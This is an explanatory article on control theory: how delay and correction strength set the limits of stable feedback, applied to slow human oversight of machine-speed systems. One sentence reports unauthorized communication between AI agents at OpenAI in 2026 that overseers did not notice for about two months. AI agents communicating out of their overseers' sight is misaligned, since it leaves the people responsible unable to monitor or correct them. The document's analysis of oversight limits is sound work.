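# Feedback delay in human oversight of machine-speed systems

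## What delay does to a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a person or device observes the state of a system, compares it with a target, and corrects the system based on the difference. Drivers run such a loop when they keep a car in its lane. Institutions also run them, for example when a central bank changes interest rates after inflation moves, or when a security team cuts off a program after noticing that it has reached servers it was supposed to leave alone. Most human oversight of automated systems works the same way, with someone watching what the system does, judging whether it has strayed, and stepping in if it has.

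A person needs time to observe a system, decide what to do and act. A machine-speed system is an automated system whose state can change materially before the person has done all three. The person's correction then responds to a state that may already have passed, so it can come too late to matter or at a moment when it makes things worse.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, developed through work on machines. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) dates the first devices for regulating liquid levels to more than 2000 years ago. Steam engines began using the centrifugal governor in the 1780s. When the engine speeds up, a pair of weighted balls swings outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine (Åström and Murray, 2006, *Feedback Systems*). Much of the mathematics came from the telephone industry, where drifting amplifiers made some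 calls too loud and others too soft. H. S. Black introduced feedback into electronic circuits in 1927, and his colleagues at Bell Telephone Laboratories later analyzed why it worked.

Feedback is useful mainly because it can correct an error without anyone knowing what caused it. But as Bechhoefer notes, adding any feedback loop can make a stable system unstable. This instability is the main drawback of feedback, and delay is its most common cause.

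### The parts of a loop

A shower with a slow mixer is a feedback loop with a delay. The *process*, the thing under control, is the water that reaches the bather. Her skin is the *sensor*. The *target* is the temperature she wants, and the *error* is the difference between the target and what she feels. She is also the *controller*, since she decides how far to turn the tap, and the tap is the *actuator*, the part that changes the process. Because the water has to travel through a pipe from the tap to the shower head, she feels no change for several seconds after she turns the tap.

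*Gain* is how strongly a controller corrects for each unit of observed error. When the water is slightly cool, a bather with a high gain gives the tap a half-turn rather than a nudge. Bechhoefer shows that in a simple loop without delay, raising the gain makes the system respond faster and leaves a smaller error, though it also lets more of the sensor's noise into the result.

*Delay*, or latency, is the time from a change in the system until the correction for it takes effect. In the shower, most of it is the time water takes to travel through the pipe, but a drowsy bather or a sticking tap would add to it. Distance is often the cause. Bechhoefer analyzes a long metal bar with a heater at one end and a thermometer some way along. The time heat takes to spread grows with the square of the distance, so a thermometer twice as far away has four times the lag, and the controller must use a lower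 gain. Moving the thermometer next to the heater shortens the lag, but the thermometer also has to be near the part of the sample that matters. Overseers of institutions face a similar tradeoff, because the indicators that change first are often not the ones people care about.

*Overshoot* is movement past the target, as when water that was too cold becomes too hot. *Oscillation* is overshoot that repeats in alternating directions. A loop is *stable* if the error dies away after a disturbance, even if the error swings back and forth a few times first, and *unstable* if the swings grow.

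Some processes are unstable even without a feedback loop. Engineers call a process *unstable* if its deviations grow by themselves unless someone corrects them. Bechhoefer's example is a broom balanced upside down on the palm, which falls over unless the hand keeps moving. The Wright brothers' first aircraft was also unstable, according to Åström and Murray, and its pilot had to correct it continuously. The shower is not an unstable process, because water that is ten degrees too cold stays ten degrees too cold until someone adjusts the tap.

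### One correction, three delays

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how delay turns a helpful correction into a harmful one. Let x(t) be the error at step t, positive when the water is too cold, and let the bather follow this rule:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here k is the gain and d is the delay in steps. At each step, the temperature changes by a fixed fraction k of the error d steps earlier. Suppose the water is at the right temperature until step 0, when someone opens a hot tap in the kitchen and leaves it running, which makes the shower one unit too cold. The bather corrects with a gain of 0.5.

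Without delay the error halves at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. With a delay of two steps, nothing happens at steps 1 and 2, because the corrections that arrive then date from before the disturbance. At step 3 the error falls to 0.5, and at step 4 it reaches zero. The water is now perfect. But the correction for the cold water of step 2 is still in the pipe, and it pushes the error to −0.5 at step 5. At step 6 the error is −0.75, which means that the shower is nearly as much too hot as it was too cold at the start. Continued to step 20, and with a delay of four steps alongside, the errors are:

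| Step | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.02 | −0.75 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.56 | −1.50 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 0.00 | −0.31 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.56 |

With a delay of two steps, each swing is about three quarters the size of the one before, and the water temperature settles. With a delay of four steps, each swing is about 1.6 times the size of the one before. The error peaks at −1.75, then at 2.88 on step 19, then at −4.66 on step 27. A bather who never touched the tap would have had a constant error of 1, so the bather who keeps correcting is worse off, even though the same rule gave a smooth return when there was no delay.

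This happens because she keeps correcting while she waits. By the time her first turn of the tap shows any effect, she has acted on d + 1 readings, all showing the water one unit too cold. Her corrections by then total 0.5 units with no delay, 1.5 with a delay of two, and 2.5 with a delay of four, against an error of 1. This is *overcorrection*, a correction so large or so late that it pushes the system past its target. At step 8 in the last column, the water is one unit too hot, but the rule is using the reading from step 4 and makes it hotter still.

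A shrewder bather would keep track of the turns she had already made and wait for them to take effect. A good thermostat does a crude version of this. Åström and Murray point out that it switches the heater off before the room reaches the set temperature, because the heating plant and the sensor both lag. This takes some knowledge of how the process responds and how long the delay is, and overseers of a new kind of system may know neither.

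How much delay is too much depends on the gain. For the stepwise rule the exact condition is known; Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. In the letters used here, the loop is stable if and only if

0 < k < 2·cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The upper limit on the gain is 2 with no delay, 0.618 with a delay of two, 0.445 with three and 0.347 with four. A gain of 0.5 is therefore safe up to a delay of two steps and unsafe from three onward. (Engineers call the largest added delay up to which a given loop stays stable its delay margin.)

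*The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) treats the same problem in continuous time, with a bather who adjusts the tap constantly instead of in steps. The temperature changes at a rate of −k times the error d seconds ago, where k is the bather's correction rate and d is the delay in the pipe. The outcome depends only on the product k·d. Below 1/e, about 0.37, the water returns smoothly to the right temperature. Between that value and π/2, about 1.57, it swings and settles, and above π/2 the swings grow. If the bather corrects 10 percent of the error per second, a two-second pipe gives a product of 0.2, and the water settles smoothly. At the same correction rate, a twenty-second pipe gives a product of 2, and the swings grow.

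The example overstates the problem in one way and understates it in another. Real swings do not grow forever, because the tap can only turn so far and the water cannot get hotter than the boiler makes it, so an unstable shower ends up swinging between limits. But the example also has only one bather. In *To Shower or Not to Shower*, Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues (1994) modeled two showers sharing a limited supply of hot water, in which each person unknowingly changes the other's water temperature while adjusting their own, and found the temperature much harder to control.

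### Steering, amplifying, and arriving too late

Complaints about slow oversight often run several different outcomes together. The shower helps to pull them apart.

Slow correction can work despite the delay. If the delay stays at the four steps that produced the growing swings but the gain is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, the error stays at 1 through step 4, falls to 0.41 by step 10, and is practically gone by step 20. After that, the water never gets more than about 0.01 too hot. This bather's information is just as old as that of the one whose shower went out of control, but she makes a smaller adjustment after each reading, so the water stays cold for longer.

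Slow correction can also arrive out of step and enlarge the swings, as in the last column of the table. This needs a correction strong enough to matter. However long the delay, the condition above leaves some positive gain at which the loop is stable, so delay by itself does not destabilize a process like the shower. A review board that takes six months to report and whose advice nobody follows may be useless, but it cannot make anything oscillate. A board that takes six months and can then halt a whole industry might. (The broom is a harder case, because there a correction that is too weak loses the broom.)

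A correction can also come too late to change anything. In the last column, the error is 1 for the first four steps whatever the gain, because no correction has taken effect yet. If the kitchen tap runs for only three steps, or the bather gives up and gets out first, the loop has no effect. Something like this happened inside OpenAI in 2026. Unauthorized communication between AI agents was visible from May, but according to an essay in War on the Rocks, nobody understood its significance until an alert in July.

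The last two problems call for different remedies. Swings that come from overcorrection shrink when the overseer reacts more gently. Reacting gently doesn't help when the correction comes too late for the event; the overseer then needs to be faster or to have put something in place beforehand. Giving a slow overseer more drastic powers, in the mistaken belief that its corrections are too weak rather than too late, may turn a harmless loop into a destabilizing one.

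### From microseconds to years

The delays cover an enormous range. At the fast end, trading firms' computers race each other to act on the same price change. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that these races most commonly last 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The figure is old, since the data come from 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015 (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*).

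A human operator with a screen and a button needs on the order of seconds to act, and a hundred thousand of the longer trading races could run end to end in one second. An incident team that has to read logs, agree on what went wrong and get permission to act will usually need days. Legislation takes years. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the history of the European Union's AI Act, which was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. That puts six and a half to seven and a half years between proposal and obligation, about thirteen powers of ten longer than a trading race. AI agents (systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal) came into wide use only after the Act had passed.

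Whether any of these figures is fast or slow depends on how far the process can move while the correction is on its way. The delay d in the worked example therefore counts steps of the process. Seven years may be prompt for a law on pensions, whose effects build up over decades. A one-second reaction is fast enough for adjusting a shower but far too slow for a trading race. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators without the right tools to oversee AI agents and intervene where necessary. Their concern is mainly that regulators will act too late. Whether forceful intervention based on old information would calm such systems or make them oscillate is a separate question, and the answer depends on gain as well as delay.

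The general question is when slow human feedback steers a fast system, when it destabilizes the system, and when it does neither.

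## How gain and delay together set the limit of stability

A bather loses control of the water temperature when her corrections are too strong given the delay in the pipe. Engineers find the exact limit by studying how a feedback loop changes a sine wave, because almost any fluctuation can be reproduced by adding sine waves of different frequencies. In a linear loop, where doubling the error doubles the correction, the waves don't affect one another, so engineers can study them one at a time.

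### A late correction to a wave

Suppose the number of harmful actions by a fleet of automated agents rises and falls around its target in a smooth wave that repeats every 120 days. An overseer who could respond instantly would tighten the rules most at the peak and loosen them most at the trough, so her correction would subtract from the wave. If the correction arrives 60 days late, which is half a cycle, the strictest rules take effect at the trough and the loosest at the peak, so the correction adds to the wave.

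Suppose the wave is sin(ωt), where ω is its angular frequency, 2π divided by the period. A correction made without delay is −g·sin(ωt), where g is its size. Delayed by half a cycle, the correction becomes −g·sin(ωt − π), which equals +g·sin(ωt).

*Phase lag* is how late a wave is, measured as a fraction of its cycle, with a full cycle counting as 360 degrees or 2π radians. *Recitation 11* (Frazzoli, 2010) shows a wave with a period of 10 seconds next to a copy that is 2.5 seconds late, a lag of a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. A delay τ turns sin(ωt) into sin(ω(t − τ)), which equals sin(ωt − ωτ). The delay adds a phase lag of ωτ without changing the wave's size.

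The same delay therefore matters much more for fast waves than for slow ones. A 30-day delay is a lag of about 30 degrees for a wave with a period of a year, 90 degrees for a period of 120 days, and 180 degrees for a period of 60 days. Ordinary sluggishness, such as a heater warming up gradually, is less harmful because each sluggish stage adds at most 90 degrees of lag and also shrinks the fast waves that it delays most. A pure delay doesn't shrink waves at all, and the lecture notes *Delay and delay margin* stress that its phase lag grows without bound as the frequency rises.

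In the shower, the lag becomes dangerous when it reaches half a cycle. The bather's correction changes how fast the temperature moves, so its effect accumulates and peaks a quarter of a cycle after the correction does. The pipe's delay has to add only another quarter of a cycle.

### The Nyquist criterion

Suppose the loop is cut at one point and a wave is fed into one end. A delay of half a cycle turns the wave upside down. The controller pushes against the error, so it inverts the wave again, and the wave comes out of the other end in step with the original. Once the loop is rejoined, the wave grows on every round if it came out larger than it went in, and dies out if it came out smaller.

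Harry Nyquist published a general test for stability based on this principle in 1932. The test is simple if faster waves come back smaller and the loop is stable when open, meaning that the process and the controller each settle when disconnected. For such a loop to be stable when closed, a wave that comes back half a cycle late must come back smaller than it left.

In symbols, let L(iω) be the complex number that describes one trip round the cut loop. Its magnitude is the ratio of the returning wave's size to the original's, and its angle is the phase shift. As ω runs through all frequencies from −∞ to ∞, L(iω) traces a curve. If the loop is stable when open, the closed loop is stable if and only if this curve does not encircle the point −1, which stands for an unchanged size and a lag of half a cycle. (Nyquist himself used +1, and according to Åström and Murray, in their chapter *Frequency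 Domain Analysis*, it was Hendrik Bode who changed it to −1.)

A delay multiplies L(iω) by e^(−iωτ), which rotates each point of the curve clockwise by the angle ωτ without changing its distance from zero. Frazzoli shows the effect for a simple process with proportional correction. Without delay, the curve never touches the negative half of the horizontal axis, so no gain makes the system unstable. With a delay, the curve becomes a spiral that crosses that half of the axis infinitely often, and a large enough gain pushes the first crossing past −1.

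### Delay margin

Two numbers summarize how close a loop is to the limit. The *crossover frequency* ω_c is the frequency at which a wave returns with its size unchanged. The *phase margin* φ_m is the extra lag that would bring the wave at this frequency to half a cycle. An added delay τ leaves ω_c where it is and uses up ω_c·τ of the phase margin, so the loop reaches its limit when the two are equal:

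delay margin = φ_m / ω_c, with φ_m in radians

*Delay and delay margin* analyzes a loop with a phase margin of about 100 degrees and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, which can tolerate an added delay of 3.49 seconds. Raising the gain tenfold moves the crossover to about 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin to 85 degrees, so the tolerable delay drops to 0.296 seconds. Strong correction and long delay thus use up the same stability margin, and a loop that corrects more strongly can tolerate less delay.

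Åström and Murray give 30 to 60 degrees as a reasonable phase margin, which is a twelfth to a sixth of a cycle. A loop with such a margin and a crossover period of 120 days can tolerate another 10 to 20 days of delay before it becomes unstable. They also warn against relying on the phase margin alone. One of their examples has a margin of 70 degrees but still oscillates badly, because its curve passes close to −1 at another frequency.

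Some loops have no crossover at all, since every wave comes back smaller than it left. Their delay margin is infinite.

### The basic loop in full

In continuous time, with τ for the delay, the shower obeys

x'(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

where x is the error and k the fraction of it corrected per unit of time. One trip round the loop is L(iω) = k·e^(−iωτ)/(iω). The size ratio is k/ω, so the crossover frequency is k. The lag at crossover is π/2 from the piling up of corrections plus kτ from the delay, which leaves a phase margin of π/2 − kτ. The loop is therefore stable as long as kτ is below π/2, the upper of the two limits that Budd gives for the shower. (Strictly, this loop is only on the edge of stability when open, because an uncorrected error stays put. The criterion still holds if the curve takes a small detour around ω = 0.)

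Exactly at the limit, the wave neither grows nor shrinks. Its frequency is k = π/(2τ), so its period is 2π/k = 4τ, or four delays. *A Brief Introduction to Delay Differential Equations and Applications* (Ouifki, 2021) gives such solutions for τ = 1 and k = π/2, and substitution shows that sin(πt/2) satisfies the equation. The bather turns the tap hardest when the water is furthest from the right temperature. The effect of that turn reaches her a quarter of a cycle later, as the water passes through the right temperature, and pushes it past to the other side.

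The lower limit comes from trying a solution that decays smoothly, x(t) = e^(−rt). Putting it into the equation gives r = k·e^(rτ), or k = r·e^(−rτ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(eτ), at r = 1/τ, so a smooth decay exists only if kτ is at most 1/e. When kτ equals 1/e, the error eventually shrinks by a factor of e, to about 37 percent, in every delay, which is the fastest possible smooth return.

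Suppose an oversight body needs 30 days from the moment something goes wrong to the moment its correction takes effect. To remain stable, it can correct at most π/(2·30), or 5.2 percent, of an error per day. To avoid oscillation, it must stay at or below 1/(30e), or 1.2 percent. The stepwise rule from the shower example, applied once a day with a delay of 30 steps, gives a stability limit of 5.1 percent, so correcting daily rather than continuously makes little difference here.

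The next table, calculated from the equation, shows what happens after a sudden, lasting error at different strengths of correction. Overshoot is a percentage of the original error.

| Correction per day | kτ | First overshoot | Size of each later swing relative to the last | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.37 | none | – | – |
| 1.7% | 0.5 | 4% | 0.04 | 245 days |
| 3.3% | 1 | 50% | 0.47 | 141 days |
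| 5.2% | 1.57 | 107% | 1.00 | 120 days |
| 6.7% | 2 | 150% | 1.38 | 113 days |

Operating near the stability limit is a poor choice, because a body that corrects just under 5.2 percent a day, though technically stable, swings from one excess to the other for years. At 1.7 and 3.5 percent a day, which correspond to phase margins of 60 and 30 degrees, the swings die out reasonably fast. The 1/e limit is stricter than most overseers need, since going slightly above it causes an overshoot of only a few percent.

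A body that wants to halve an error within a week of its first effective correction has to correct at least 7 percent a day, which is stable only if its total delay stays under 22 days. Frazzoli advises designers to plan the loop without the delay, then check how much phase margin the delay leaves and, if it is too little, lower the gain or add *phase lead*. Adding lead means basing part of the correction on the direction in which the error is moving. This makes up for some of the delay but requires a signal clean enough to show a trend.

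### When the process settles by itself

Many deviations fade without help. A hot room cools, and a fashion for some misuse of a product may pass. *Natural damping* is this tendency of a deviation to shrink on its own, here at a rate a:

x'(t) = −a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

The damping acts on the present error, while the overseer acts on an old one. Each trip round the loop now multiplies a wave's size by k/√(ω² + a²). This factor is largest for very slow waves, where it is k/a. If k is less than a, every wave comes back smaller than it left, so the loop has no crossover and no delay can destabilize it. The loop is also stable at every delay when k equals a, as Nishiguchi (2021) proves in *Stability region and critical delay*, with a new derivation of a result he credits to Hayes.

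If k is larger than a, the crossover frequency is √(k² − a²). The damped process itself adds a lag of arccos(a/k) there, which leaves a phase margin of arccos(−a/k). Dividing one by the other gives the longest delay at which the loop is stable:

τ = arccos(−a/k) / √(k² − a²)

Frazzoli's worked example fits this formula, with a = 1 and a delay of 1. He finds that the loop is stable for gains below 2.26. Without damping, the limit would be 1.57.

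The main exception to the claim that slow feedback destabilizes is a regulator whose corrections (of strength k) are weaker than the forces already pulling the system back (of strength a). Such a regulator cannot make the system unstable, however slow it is. But it can remove at most half of the error caused by a steady push, such as a commercial incentive that keeps producing the same violation. Without an overseer, the error settles at the strength of the push divided by a. With her, it settles at the push divided by a + k, which is at least half as large if k is at most a. To remove nine tenths of the error, she needs k to be nine times a, well into the range where delay can destabilize the system.

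Damping also helps strong overseers less than one might hope. If deviations fade by 2 percent a day on their own, the most that the body with a 30-day delay can safely correct rises only from 5.2 to 6.6 percent a day.

Damping that comes and goes can make the basic loop less stable, although constant damping never does. Berezansky and Braverman (2016) show this in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a non-delay term*, using a loop that takes one reading per period and corrects at a constant rate until the next. With a gain of 1.8, the error changes sign each period and shrinks to 80 percent of its former size, so the loop is stable. They then add strong damping during roughly the first quarter of each period, just enough to bring the error to zero. The correction still follows the reading from the start of the period, so it continues and pushes the error past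 zero. Each error is now about 1.34 times the size of the one before. An institutional equivalent would be a firm that repairs a fault right after an inspection but still receives the full penalty program.

### The price of stability

A stable loop can still make some fluctuations worse. For a wave of disturbance at frequency ω, feedback multiplies the resulting error by the size of

S(iω) = 1 / (1 + L(iω))

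which engineers call the *sensitivity function*. Feedback reduces fluctuations for which the size of S is below 1 and amplifies those for which it is above 1, as Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, explains. Amplification is worst where L comes closest to −1, which in a loop with a thin margin is near the crossover frequency.

A theorem of Bode's limits how much of this a designer can avoid. Plot the logarithm of the size of S against frequency, so that reductions lie below zero and amplifications above. In the basic loop without delay the total area is −πk/2, and the whole curve lies below zero: prompt feedback reduces every fluctuation and amplifies none. With any delay at all, the total area is exactly zero. Whatever the overseer gains at slow frequencies she pays back at faster ones. Åström calls this the water-bed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place makes it pop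 up in another. (Delay isn't the only cause. Most mechanical systems respond so weakly to fast signals that, as Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, notes, their area is zero too. For a process that grows by itself the area is positive, which is worse.)

The table illustrates the trade-off for the body with the 30-day delay. It gives the factor by which the body's feedback multiplies fluctuations of different periods at two strengths of correction, again calculated from the equation.

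| Period of the fluctuation | Correcting 1.2% a day | Correcting 3.3% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 years | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 1 year | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| 180 days | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| 137 days | 1.35 | 3.13 |
| 60 days | 0.99 | 0.95 |

At 3.3 percent a day, the body cuts yearly fluctuations by about 40 percent but roughly triples those that take four and a half months. At 1.2 percent a day, it produces no oscillation of its own but makes yearly fluctuations slightly worse. The better rate depends on how quickly the disturbances vary. If they are mostly slow drifts over several years, the stronger correction is clearly worth the amplification of faster fluctuations, while a system that gets most of its shocks every few months might do better with almost no correction.

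No choice of gain removes the limits imposed by the delay. Even just below the stability limit, the basic loop reduces only fluctuations with an angular frequency below 0.96/τ, or a period longer than about 6.5 delays. At every stable gain, it amplifies all fluctuations with periods between 2.2 and 6.5 delays, which is 66 to 195 days for a 30-day delay. The figures differ somewhat for other loops, but the limit is still roughly 1/τ. Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* treats a delay as roughly equivalent to a process that first moves the wrong way when corrected. Combined with one of Åström's rules for such processes, this limits the crossover frequency to about 1.15/τ if no fluctuation may grow more than twofold. The equivalence is crude, giving a gain limit of 3 in Frazzoli's example, where the true limit is 2.26.

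The water-bed effect also qualifies the exception for damped processes. If deviations fade by 2 percent a day and the overseer corrects 1.8 percent a day, no delay can destabilize the loop, because the correction rate k is below the fading rate a. But with a delay of one year, the loop multiplies fluctuations with a period of about 27 months by more than six. The people living under such a loop might find it hard to tell from an unstable one.

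### Where institutions break the assumptions

All these limits assume a linear response, a fixed gain and a constant delay. Institutions seldom provide any of the three.

Human overseers often respond more like a switch than a dial. Consider an agency that tightens its rules at a fixed pace while its latest report shows too much harm, and loosens them at the same pace while the report shows too little. Let b be the speed at which either policy moves the error. With a delay of τ, the agency continues each policy for τ too long, so the error overshoots the target by b·τ in each direction. The error keeps zigzagging at a constant size, with a period of 4τ. A fixed response is very strong relative to small errors and weak relative to large ones, so the swings settle at the size where these effects balance. Åström and Murray analyze such switches by giving them a gain that depends on the size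 of the wave, and predict a steady oscillation where this gain times L equals −1.

Limits on the process, such as the boiler's in the shower, have a similar effect. Ouifki describes a population model, due to Hutchinson, in which growth depends on how large the population was some time ago. Past π/2, the population's swings settle into a regular cycle. For an institution, the ceiling might be a full shutdown. One of the stability limits largely holds for nonlinear systems too. Åström and Murray describe the *small gain theorem*, by which a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Gain here means the largest factor by which a part can enlarge any signal. The condition does not depend on timing. In the damped process, an overseer whose response never exceeds k times the error, with k below a, is therefore safe even if the response is irregular.

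Gain also drifts. If an overseer corrects 3 percent of the error a day in quiet times and 7 percent after a scandal, with the same 30-day delay, the system is stable at 3 percent and unstable at 7 percent. Delay may vary with time or with the state of the system, for example when a surge of incidents lengthens the review queue. The overseer then reacts most slowly when the error is largest.

The stricter 1/e limit is more useful under such conditions. Berezansky and Braverman show that it extends to loops in which gain and delay both vary, as long as the correction always pushes toward the target. The loop is stable and does not oscillate if the fractions corrected over any period as long as the current delay add up to less than 1/e. No amount of damping, steady or intermittent, can then destabilize it. A body with a 30-day delay meets this condition if it corrects 1.2 percent a day. If a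 crisis lengthens its delay to 60 days, it has to halve its daily correction to keep the guarantee.

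## Supervising a process that grows by itself

If an overseer's delay doubles, she can keep a loop like the shower stable by halving her correction, because water that is too cold doesn't get colder while she waits. In an unstable process, like balancing a broom on the palm, the deviation grows during the wait. A correction that is too weak can therefore fail as badly as one that is too strong, and doing nothing is not safe.

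The simplest unstable process is

x'(t) = p·x(t)

where x is the deviation from the target and p its growth rate. The deviation doubles in a time T = ln 2 / p. During a delay τ it grows by a factor of e^(pτ), which equals 2^(τ/T). Suppose a self-copying program spreads through a company's network, and the number of infected machines doubles every 12 hours. If the security team needs three days to notice the program, agree on a response and put it into effect, the number doubles six times in the meantime. The team then faces 64 infected machines for every one there was at the start. A team that needs two days faces 16.

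### How the workable range closes

Now add an overseer who corrects a fraction k of the deviation per unit of time, using information that is τ old:

x'(t) = p·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Her gain k has to exceed p, because otherwise the deviation outgrows the correction even without a delay. The delay also sets a maximum, as it does in the shower. The equation is the one for a process with natural damping, except that growth at the rate p replaces fading at the rate a. The longest delay at which the loop is stable is therefore

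τ = arccos(p/k) / √(k² − p²)

Lowering the gain k lengthens this delay, but k cannot go below p, and as k approaches p the formula approaches 1/p. (Writing p/k as cos θ turns it into θ/(p·tan θ), which is largest when θ is close to zero.) Proportional correction therefore works only if pτ is below 1. The delay τ has to be shorter than 1.44 doubling times, so the deviation can grow at most 2.7-fold before a correction takes effect.

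The next table, calculated from the formula, shows how the minimum and the maximum gain converge.

| Delay, in doubling times | Growth during the delay | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2-fold | p | 8.4·p |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | p | 3.9·p |
| 1 | 2-fold | p | 1.67·p |
| 1.25 | 2.4-fold | p | 1.23·p |
| 1.4 | 2.6-fold | p | 1.05·p |
| 1.44 | 2.7-fold | none | none |

With a delay of a quarter of a doubling time, an overseer can misjudge the strength of her measures severalfold and still keep control. At 1.25 doubling times, she has to judge it to within about 20 percent, and few institutions know their own measures that well. For the program that doubles every 12 hours, measures of any strength fail once the delay reaches 17 hours.

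### The Middleton–Miller bound

Proportional correction uses only the size of the deviation. A rule that also responds to how fast the deviation is changing can tolerate more delay, but there is still a limit. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that if a process has a mode that grows steadily at the rate p, no linear time-invariant controller has a delay margin (the delay up to which the controlled system stays stable) above 2/p. In that time, the mode would double about 2.9 times if left uncorrected, growing 7.4-fold.

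The proof first replaces the delay with a simpler element, (1 − εs)/(1 + εs), where s = iω for a wave of frequency ω. Like the delay, this element shifts waves in time without changing their size. When ε reaches 1/p, the element cancels the growing mode, so the controller can no longer detect or influence that mode. Any controller must therefore lose stability at or before that value of ε. At the frequency where this happens, a plain delay of no more than 2/p produces the same phase lag and the same loss of stability.

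*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) defines the delay margin for one fixed controller that has to keep the process stable at every delay from zero up to the margin. The theorem's bound therefore applies to an overseer who follows the same rule whether her information is fresh or stale. It doesn't rule out stabilizing a process with a single, known delay longer than 2/p. It also doesn't cover rules that change over time. Middleton and Miller cite earlier work by Miller and Davison in which time-varying controllers achieve any desired delay margin. The theorem also doesn't cover an overseer who switches the process off for good, because a switch is not a linear controller.

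For a process with a single growing mode, controllers can be designed to tolerate delays arbitrarily close to 2/p. But Middleton and Miller found that such controllers had very poor gain margins, so a small error in the assumed strength of the correction can destabilize the loop. The limit is lower for processes that first move the wrong way when corrected. A security patch might have this effect if it reveals the hole to attackers before most users have installed it. For these processes the limit is 2/p − 2/z, where z is larger when the wrong-way response passes sooner. This limit falls to zero as z approaches p.

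These limits determine which problems a slow institution can handle. A body with a 30-day delay can use proportional correction only on deviations that take more than 21 days to double. A more sophisticated fixed rule could in principle lower that threshold to between 10 and 11 days, but with no safety margin.

### Acting on a forecast

An overseer who knows her delay can base each correction on where the process will be when the correction takes effect. To predict this, she multiplies the latest measurement by e^(pτ), the factor by which the process grows during the delay, and adds the effect of corrections already on their way. If her model is perfect, any gain above p stabilizes the process, however long the delay.

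When a supervisor acts on a forecast, her errors grow along with the process. Suppose 100 machines are infected, the number doubles six times during the team's three-day delay, and the team counts only 95. It forecasts 6,080 infections and prepares to clean that many machines at once, but by then there are 6,400. The 5 percent counting error leaves 320 machines infected, more than three times as many as at the start. A wrong growth rate is worse. If the count is right but the true rate is 10 percent higher than the team believes, the infection grows 97-fold instead of 64-fold, and about 3,300 machines remain infected. Each round of correction leaves a smaller problem than before only if the forecast's relative error is less than e^(−pτ), where p is the growth rate and τ is the delay. For six doublings, that limit is 1.6 percent.

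*Effects of Time Delay on Feedback Stabilisation over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2004) derives a related limit for a loop whose signal passes through a noisy channel with a known delay. With one growing mode, the lowest ratio of signal power to noise at which a linear time-invariant controller can stabilize the loop is 2p·e^(2pτ), where p is the mode's growth rate and τ is the delay. A delay of six doubling times raises the requirement by a factor of 64², or 4,096. Without delay, an overseer needs only slightly more than one bit of information per doubling time, according to a result of Nair and Evans that the formula matches in that case.

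One well-known method of prediction, the Smith predictor, fails on unstable processes even when its model is exact. It runs two copies of the model alongside the real process, one with the delay and one without. The controller acts on the output of the undelayed copy plus a correction term e, the difference between the real measurement and the delayed copy. Every control action affects the real process and the delayed copy equally, so it cancels out of this difference, which leaves

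e'(t) = p·e(t) + disturbances

The discrepancy e grows here whatever the controller does, whereas it would fade if the process settled by itself. If a controller holds the undelayed copy plus e at zero, the real deviation is e(t) − e(t−τ), which also grows. A predictor for an unstable process has to restart from each new measurement and project forward by only one delay, so that old discrepancies don't accumulate.

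### When the force is limited

So far the overseer could correct as strongly as she liked. Suppose instead that her largest possible correction is U, so that at full effort x' = p·x − U. The deviation shrinks only if it is below U/p when the correction takes effect. Since it grows by e^(pτ) during the delay, recovery is possible only while the deviation at the start of the delay is below

(U/p)·e^(−pτ)

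If the security team can clean 100 machines an hour, U/p is about 1,730 machines. With the three-day delay, the team can stop the outbreak only if fewer than 27 machines were infected when the delay began. Either doubling the team or shortening the delay by 12 hours raises that limit to 54.

In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, made the argument without the delay term. An unstable system under bounded control is only locally stable, because beyond some deviation even full force leaves it diverging. Limits on how fast a control can move have the same effect. Stein's examples include the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, whose pitch deviations could grow at a rate of 6 per second and so double in about 0.12 seconds. In simulations with rate-limited control surfaces, the aircraft responded normally to small commands, but past a certain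 size, a slightly larger command made it diverge.

A record of successful small corrections is therefore weak evidence that an overseer could handle a large deviation. Stein's rule of thumb is that a control loop should work reliably up to a frequency at least ten times the growth rate. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. Several teams worked on its controls, but none found a design that met the usual stability standards, so it flew under an exemption.

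### Epidemic restrictions in 2020

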